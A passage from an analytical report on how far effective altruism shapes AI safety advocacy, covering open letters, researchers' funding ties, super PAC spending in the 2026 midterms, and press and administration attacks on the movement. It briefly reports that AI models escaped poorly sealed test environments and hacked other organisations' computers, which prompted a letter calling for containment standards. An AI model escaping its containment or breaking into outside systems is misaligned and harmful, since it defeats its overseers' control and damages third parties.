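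Other letters that year came from different groups. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported. The dispute had begun when Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In July, more than 50 companies signed a letter defending AI models that anyone can download, and the head of Nvidia promoted the letter. That month, over 200 participants at an assembly of Nobel laureates called for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for efforts to make a coordinated slowdown possible, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

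*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, is the hardest letter to classify. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) noted that all 1,134 original signatories worked at companies building the most advanced AI. The number of signatories later rose to 1,324. They feared that companies would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

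The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Reuters reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter. MATS's profile of one Guidelight researcher lists earlier jobs at Forethought, a research organisation that William MacAskill helped to found, and at GovAI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. That is a tie to the movement's network, but one person's career is weak evidence about a whole organisation. Encode has quite different origins. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 while still at school, and its first campaign opposed using algorithms to decide who should stay in jail before trial.

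Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and an employee takes little risk in signing a text that their chief executive has approved. Most of the signatories may have been sincere, but the more than a thousand signatures from a few companies are not all independent opinions.

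The signatories don't represent the companies' staff either. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a tally that compares early signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic had about a fifth of the employees at these three companies but half of the signatures. The LinkedIn figures include salespeople and lawyers, so the proportion of researchers who signed was probably higher. Not signing doesn't show disagreement, because many employees may not have seen the letter in time or may dislike signing things.

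The signatories had very different hopes. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to a future with many artificial superintelligences. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

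According to thezvi, the letter's vagueness was deliberate, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer important names. Nate Soares of MIRI found this frustrating. He suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. The pause letter, by contrast, had signatories whose fears were milder than those it expressed.

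An October letter is the best counterexample to the pattern of EA-linked organisers. In it, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among them. David Lie, a computer security professor in Toronto, told BetaKit that scientists had drafted the letter themselves after talking to colleagues in AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

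The scientists were worried about a practical problem. Over the summer, AI models from several companies had escaped from badly sealed test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. The scientists wanted companies to disconnect such models from the internet during testing, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Other signatories included Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead research at Canada's government-backed AI safety institute. LeCun did not sign and blamed the incidents on engineering failures rather than any existential danger. But someone could agree with him and still support better containment, so it is hard to infer scientists' views on existential danger from whether they signed.

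Lie's account covers who wrote the letter but not who funds the writers' research. Some of the 400 scientists have surely had EA-linked grants, as Bengio has. Still, producing the letter does not seem to have required an advocacy group.

| Letter | Main request | Organisers | Organisers' tie to EA | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute | Borderline | Over 30,000 people |
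| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a priority | Center for AI Safety | Funding | Selected experts and public figures |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Borderline | About 134,000 people |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for a possible slowdown | Employees, with two non-profits and help from OpenAI | Unclear | 1,324 company employees |
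| Containment letter, October 2026 | International standards and a register of incidents | Academic scientists | None known | About 400 scientists |

The pattern fits the first three letters fairly well and the last two poorly. Organisers close to EA made open letters about AI catastrophe famous, but by 2026 other people were writing them too.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

The same few scientists appear on most of these lists, and reporters often cite them as evidence that the danger is real. Whether they count as EA voices depends on which kind of connection to EA one considers.

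Geoffrey Hinton's only publicly known tie to effective altruism is a shared belief that AI could destroy humanity. Alexander recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance of that outcome at between 10% and 50%. Universities, Canadian public funders and Google paid for most of his research, and there is no sign that EA-linked donors funded it. He does not appear to have ever identified as an effective altruist.

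Hinton has also done more than sign letters. In 2024 he co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in Science announced by the University of Oxford (2024). Well-known co-authors sometimes do little of the writing, but they have to read the paper and are answerable for its whole argument, whereas people who sign a letter can say afterwards that they agreed with it overall but not with every part.

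Yoshua Bengio is tied to effective altruism by funding as well as belief. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for AI safety research to his institute in Montreal, now called Mila. When Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, it had about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The last of these distributes money on behalf of other donors, so its name doesn't identify the original donor. LawZero hasn't said how much each donor gave, so it is impossible to calculate the EA-linked share.

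The timing makes it unlikely that this money bought Bengio's opinion. The 2017 grant did not turn Bengio into a campaigner, and Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction statement about two years before LawZero existed. By then Bengio had shared the Turing Award and led a large institute with plenty of government money. More plausibly, the donors chose Bengio because Bengio already agreed with them about the danger. Their money still gives these warnings more weight by paying for staff and research. In November 2026 Bengio was still warning that society was unprepared, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

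Stuart Russell has the closest funding tie of the three. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help start his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and about $11.4 million more in 2021. Other donors, including the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, have supported it too. A count of EA-funded papers would have to include much of the centre's work.

Yet Russell's interest in AI safety predates effective altruism. In the first edition of their standard AI textbook, published in 1995, Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Without grants, Russell could still have studied that question as a Berkeley professor, though probably with fewer students working on it.

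None of the three is known to identify with EA, two have received EA-linked money, and all three share the movement's concern about catastrophe. A critic who uses the belief test would count all three as part of EA, but would also have to count Wiener, who died in 1964, before the movement existed.

Winfield, by contrast, appears to have none of the three ties. He co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helped to write an international standard on making autonomous systems transparent, and has worked on a "flight recorder" that would let investigators find out why a robot hurt someone. A British public research council paid for much of that project. He objected that chatbot makers had ignored ordinary caution: "All of this is just bad engineering". He still signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which shows that its organisers could win support from people who did not share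 their main fear.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also sought experts' views, through a review rather than an open letter. After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to assess the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026.

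The selection wasn't entirely neutral. The British government chose Bengio as chair, and a smaller team did most of the writing, with administrative help from Britain's AI institute. But the senior advisers included sceptics as well as Hinton and Russell. One was Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Another was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had called the pause letter misleading in an article he co-wrote.

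The experts agreed that advanced AI was already causing some harms, such as scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions. They also agreed that developers still understood little about how their systems worked and that all existing safety methods had serious limits. They made no policy recommendations.

They did not agree about extinction. The 2025 edition records a broad consensus that the systems of the time could not escape human control in a catastrophic way. Some experts thought it implausible that later systems might do so within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because the result would be so bad. These views predate the escapes from test environments in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

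An open letter could hardly show this spread of opinion. Dietterich and Hinton could both contribute to the report because it had room for their disagreement, whereas a letter would have had to leave one of them out or use wording vague enough for both to sign. The report therefore gives a better picture of what a broad group of experts accepts. It can't show how common each opinion is among researchers, since governments picked people for their expertise and perhaps their politics, and nobody published a vote.

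## Campaign spending, lobbying and policy fellowships

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but advocacy groups do, and they also draft bills, meet lawmakers and pay for election adverts. Some share funders, staff or even a name with research organisations, which makes it easy to confuse the two. The advocacy groups' spending is good evidence of who speaks for AI safety research in politics, but a poor guide to who does the research.

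### What the records show and hide

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), as well as the money it spends for or against candidates, called "independent expenditures". Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, reported that it received $25.2 million and paid out $13.4 million from January to March, and had $51.1 million left at the end of that period (FEC, 2026).

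Ordinary PACs can give limited amounts to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and each employee can give it at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

The donor named in a super PAC's filings may be a non-profit. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby, and they can spend on elections as long as that isn't their primary activity. They don't have to name their donors when they do either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls groups that use this secrecy in elections "dark money" groups. An engineer who gives $1 million directly to a super PAC is named in its filings, but if the money goes through a 501(c)(4), the filings name only the non-profit.

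Lobbying reports give an organisation's quarterly total and the subjects it lobbied on, but not the amount for each bill. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta also lobbies on privacy and many other subjects, so its total doesn't show how much it spent on AI.

Non-profit tax returns list income, top salaries and outgoing grants, but they usually come out long after the money has moved and without donors' names. Grant databases name the funder and the recipient, but funders publish them voluntarily and can leave things out, as Coefficient has with its largest AI safety grant.

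### Bankman-Fried's super PAC

The first big election spending with a clear tie to EA was officially meant to help prevent pandemics. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried gave $27 million to a super PAC called Protect Our Future, which spent about $24 million, mostly in Democratic primaries. More than $10 million went to supporting Carrick Flynn in a new congressional district in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. He finished second, with about half as many votes as the winner.

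The PAC did better with candidates who were already strong. It spent about $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who won her primary in North Carolina. She won another primary in 2026 with $1.6 million of support from a super PAC that favours AI regulation. Their support for the same candidate is weak evidence of a link between the two PACs, because many groups support likely winners.

Protect Our Future easily meets the funding test because one prominent effective altruist supplied nearly all its money. It is much less useful as evidence about AI, which was not its stated cause, and it lost its influence when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

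### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Donors can also influence policy by paying for staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them while they work there. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. By then, Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most involved in AI.

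Critics told Politico that this network was pushing Congress to focus on fears of an AI apocalypse rather than present harms. They also thought the policies it favoured, such as licences for advanced AI, could protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon replied that its fellowships did not pursue a policy agenda.

Outside organizations have long funded congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for its fellows working on AI. If funding fellows gives the funder influence, these companies were gaining it too.

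Politico established who paid the Horizon fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any of them had changed a law. Its reporting on RAND, a large think tank, is better evidence of influence. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and its researchers helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. But RAND has advised governments for decades, and the Biden administration might have consulted it without that money. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

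### The advocacy groups

The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk, does technical research and trains newcomers. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies and does no research. Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre are public, but the Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4), can keep its donors private.

In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded while still at school, was another sponsor. It campaigns and lobbies but does no technical research. Its past donors include the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower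 law followed in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute lobbies and funds other people's research. Its funders and open letters suggest that it is close to EA but does not depend on the movement's main donors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington and publishes policy analysis. It is also a 501(c)(4) and does not have to name its donors.

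ControlAI and PauseAI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. ControlAI, which began in Britain, tries to persuade lawmakers one by one, while PauseAI organises volunteers and protests. Neither does technical research. PauseAI depends largely on individual donors, some of whom give through Manifund. ControlAI does not have to publish a list of its donors.

Counting these groups as part of AI safety research overstates how much of the field is campaigning. McAleese avoided this by listing technical and non-technical work separately in the headcount.

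### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans, and it later added one for supporters of data centres.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $80.8 million in donations to the network. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together, so four people supplied about 93% of the total. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future announced a total of more than $140 million in April. The difference may include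 pledges and gifts to the network's non-profit arm, which does not disclose its donors.

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded a rival network a few months later. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million (74%) from Public First Action. The campaign finance filings don't identify the original donors of that $15.4 million.

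### Anthropic's money

Anthropic is Public First Action's best-known donor. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million, citing the misuse of AI and the danger of systems acting against their users' intentions (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. But Anthropic said neither gift could pay for efforts to influence a candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that this contradicted what most people had assumed.

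The gifts may still have helped the network's election work. A 501(c)(4) normally has to keep political activity below half of its spending, so if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education and policy, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Transformer warns that the real limit could be much lower.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million from six people at Anthropic, including Amodei. Working there doesn't show whether they identify with EA.

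Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) noted that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. At least $60 million must therefore have come from other donors, few of whom are publicly known.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own fundraising total | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
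| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | About $25.9 million |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections |
| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Part with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The $25.9 million for Public First is the sum of Transformer's 1 December figure for Jobs and Democracy and Citation Needed's October figure for Defending Our Values, so it may be slightly low.

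White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 seats. Groups other than Leading the Future spent about $41 million of that, slightly more than half, but some of them were neither for nor against stronger regulation. In late June, Fortune (2026) put spending at almost $28 million for "pro-safety" groups and $22 million for "pro-innovation" groups, so supporters of regulation had outspent opponents during the main primaries.

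### Who won

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June, Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future defeated its main target, but Stan notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

The Bores race distorts any summary of Public First's politics. By 22 October, two-thirds of the group's spending had supported Democrats, by Citation Needed's count. Excluding that race, it had spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats.

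| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Public First for Bores, Leading the Future against | Bores lost |
| Illinois 2, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
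| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2 | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes most of these November results. Guardrails Alliance presents itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. In Colorado, the winner also had $977,000 of support in the primary from a super PAC that a cryptocurrency billionaire funded to promote AI regulation.

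Supporters of regulation did somewhat better in November, but the results show little about what their money achieved. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", might have lost even if AI groups had run no ads.

The networks also avoided many close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's autumn spending went to safe seats, where a donor can please a future lawmaker but is unlikely to change who wins.

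Even the industry's filings give an incomplete picture of its spending. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation.

### Does EA money direct AI regulation?

In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, September 2026), Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and argued that its money runs through the institutions trying to build and govern AI. Pirate Wires reported that six EA-aligned grant-makers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025.

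That number is far too high as a measure of spending on AI policy, because only about a third of Coefficient's giving that year went to AI safety, and much of that paid for research and training. The published grant records don't give a reliable total for policy work.

Good evidence supports a weaker version of the charge, that EA-linked donors helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda and train people who could write rules about it. These donors paid for fellows in Congress, supported RAND while it was helping draft an executive order, and funded the research centre whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047.

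It is harder to argue that they direct regulation. The governor vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked the executive order, and Bores lost despite $15 million of support. If lobbyists had the power Sankar describes, they should have won more often. Their opponents were also rich. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future almost twice what Public First's super PACs spent on candidates. These defeats don't rule out influence, since advocates can lose a vote and still persuade lawmakers to take up a subject.

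The largest uncertainty is who gave the $60 million or more that Public First Action had raised by June from donors other than Anthropic. Those donors have not come forward, so EA-linked donors might have given most of the money or almost none of it. If they gave most of it, they would be the main funders of the campaign for stronger rules.

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient promised that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep Coefficient's policy funding independent. This answers one part of the charge, the suspicion that its policy work might benefit companies it has invested in. According to Manifund, the foundation reports that Coefficient plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, though the shares' future value is uncertain.

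This largely keeps Coefficient from profiting when a rule raises a company's value. A small conflict of interest remains, because Coefficient wants the malaria charity to do well and the charity would gain if the shares rose. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. The policy doesn't address Sankar's main objection, which is to the donors' beliefs.

### The charge that EA is too close to AI companies

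Other critics think EA is too friendly to the industry to regulate it properly. Williams argues that the movement is too willing to hand the future over to AI and that humanists should lead the effort to stop it. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a related argument, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. His organisation received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, so the grants evidently did not secure his agreement.

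In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. The Amodeis reject the EA label, which makes the first claim doubtful on the identity test. The second claim is plausible, given the founders' pledges and how many of the charities they might choose have ties to EA.

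This criticism has some force because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Someone who expects a company's shares to fund decades of philanthropy has a reason to oppose a law that would close the company, even if they want none of the money for themselves. The rules Anthropic supports would also let it keep building advanced AI, and Citation Needed notes that critics accuse the company of favouring policies that would help its business.

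But EA-linked money also supports efforts to restrain AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn and Moskovitz finance, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival companies check one another's security before releasing new models. A movement wholly captured by the industry probably wouldn't pay for this, though companies can accept inspections much more easily than a ban.

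The distinction between the two networks matters less to campaign-finance reformers. Campaign Legal Center counts OpenAI and Anthropic among a small group of companies, executives and investors that gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. Both networks relied on people who stood to make fortunes from AI, although they wanted different laws.

The table classifies twelve organisations by their main work. It lists two kinds of work for MIRI because MIRI began with research and now spends much of its effort trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence.

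| Organisation | Research or advocacy | Main known funders | EA-linked money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Research | Coefficient Giving | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Research | Coefficient Giving, plus paid work for companies and governments | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Both | Open Philanthropy, and FTX in 2022 | Yes |
| MIRI | Both | Individual donors, formerly Open Philanthropy | Yes, in the past |
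| Future of Life Institute | Both | Vitalik Buterin and the Musk Foundation | Borderline |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy | No duty to name donors | Not established |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advocacy, with policy analysis | No duty to name donors | Not established |
| Encode | Advocacy | Omidyar Network and Future of Life Institute | Borderline |
| ControlAI | Advocacy | No duty to name donors | Not established |
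| PauseAI | Advocacy | Individual donors, some through Manifund | Borderline |
| Public First Action | Advocacy | Anthropic and undisclosed donors | Not established |
| Leading the Future | Advocacy | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | None known |

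## Press coverage, political messaging and opinion polls

Most of what the public knows about AI safety comes from the news. By the autumn of 2026, much of that news presented the field as a project of effective altruists. Reporters looking for colourful characters and officials who wanted to discredit calls for regulation both helped to create this image.

### Early coverage

FTX's collapse and Gebru's essay in Wired put EA in the news in November 2022. After the pause letter of March 2023, journalists began writing guides to the people arguing about AI. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) mentioned both Musk, who had signed the letter, and Yudkowsky, who had written in Time that the dangers of AI might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprinted Washington Post guide, described the groups debating AI as strange but influential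 subcultures. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) included one group worried about far-future risks and another alarmed by the chatbots and fake videos already in use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that these two groups had been at odds for several years, but press coverage, open letters and social media posts made the tensions more noticeable.

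Guides like these made the debate easier to follow, but they featured people with striking opinions. A researcher who makes image classifiers more reliable doesn't belong to a faction and gives a reporter little to write about.

### The charge before September 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has catalogued hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI, and who traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. Evidence about who funds campaigning doesn't establish why Americans distrust AI, since they may be worried about their jobs or electricity bills.

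According to Futrelle (2026), in the Nation article *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Sacks also says that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that hurt their competitors, and that the larger aim is global control of AI.

Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked "defective altruism" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. Forlini also quotes him criticising EA for "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, a remark that probably dates from the same dispute.

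In May 2026 John Nolte, a columnist at the right-wing outlet Breitbart, wrote that the real existential risk was EA reaching its "sinister globalist goal". Around that time, some Trump allies wondered whether Humans First, which campaigns for AI safety among conservatives, was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests that poses as a popular one. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which prompted the suspicion. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, had signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release.

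As with the open letters, who started the campaign is a separate question from who supports it. Effective altruists may have helped to set up Humans First, but that doesn't explain why Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists agreed with its letter. One conservative who belongs to both Humans First and EA complained on the EA forum that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign.

### The September campaign

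On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Duncan notes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the work that makes large models capable. One of the month's most widely read warnings therefore came from someone whose job was not safety research.

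The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that an EA network orchestrated the coverage. He says Coxon had belonged to this network before joining either OpenAI or Anthropic, and that it helped publicise the resignation. He accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere. Good publicity might explain why more than a hundred million people read the post within a day, but it doesn't affect whether the post was right.

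AI agents had been hacking outside companies, and Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development. Chip stocks fell after Amodei's comments. On 14 September, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and told the head of Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax."

Sankar published his essay the same day. He compared EA's "doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed a special right to direct everyone else. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells AI software to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

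By the next day the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026). On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

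The following week, a memo about EA circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was.

In the memo, the adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists' interest in whether shrimp can suffer. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the EA network and called their connections "The Anthropic knot", but did not directly tie Dario Amodei to the causes listed in the memo.

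Whether EA built a pipeline depends on what the adviser meant, because the memo uses one word for several routes into AI safety. EA-linked donors paid for many of the courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. But Hinton learned about neural networks in universities and at Google, and Coxon's warning came from inside the industry.

Amodei seems to have become a target partly for political reasons. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

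EA is also easy to caricature. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of members leaned left, 69% were male, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. These figures don't help establish whether members do most AI safety research.

Reporters gave several explanations for the administration's campaign. Scribner emphasised the administration's fear of falling behind China. Futrelle thought Trump was worried about the stock market, which depended heavily on AI spending. Forlini described the attack on EA as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. These motives are compatible, and all of them would give officials a reason to exaggerate EA's role, because one unusual movement is much easier to dismiss than millions of people with independent reasons to worry.

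### Attacks from the left

Left-wing magazines attacked EA in the same weeks, but for nearly opposite reasons. Futrelle ridiculed the right's conspiracy theory about globalists and argued that EA's excesses were far worse than its pessimism about AI. He described EA as a project to make charitable giving more logical that had turned into something much stranger.

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. It calls the Department of War's first post "seemingly unprompted", though Hegseth and Sacks had been attacking EA for months.

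Critics on the right say EA wants to hold back American AI companies, while critics on the left say it serves the rich men who own them. Both can cite real examples, since EA-linked donors have funded campaigns to restrain AI and have also invested in Anthropic. But both describe a divided movement as though it had one purpose, and both have an incentive to make it look powerful.

Some critics focus more on character and expertise. Torres calls EA a "dangerous cult" and recalls that a colleague at a Cambridge research centre described it as "the devil" in 2019. Duncan mainly criticises the rationalist community. He thinks the public should know about its history of abusive experiments and race science before trusting its former members on AI.

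In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that neglects ordinary drone accidents and spends almost all its money on graduates and bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out life on earth. Greenwood has a reasonable point that money for remote dangers can crowd out work on familiar ones. But the comparison fits the AI safety research that philanthropists fund much better than it fits the whole field, where thousands of papers deal with problems like noisy data and reliability.

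People's financial interests and party loyalty don't always suggest the same side of the argument, either. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

### The movement's replies

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety", but agreed that AI safety currently gets more emphasis than any other cause. He thought the movement should explain itself better because its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them.

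AFP's article, published by eNCA, quotes other people who attended an EA conference in New York in October. One of them, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, described EA as a movement based on values rather than identity. This description fits the evidence that many people accept EA's ideas without calling themselves effective altruists.

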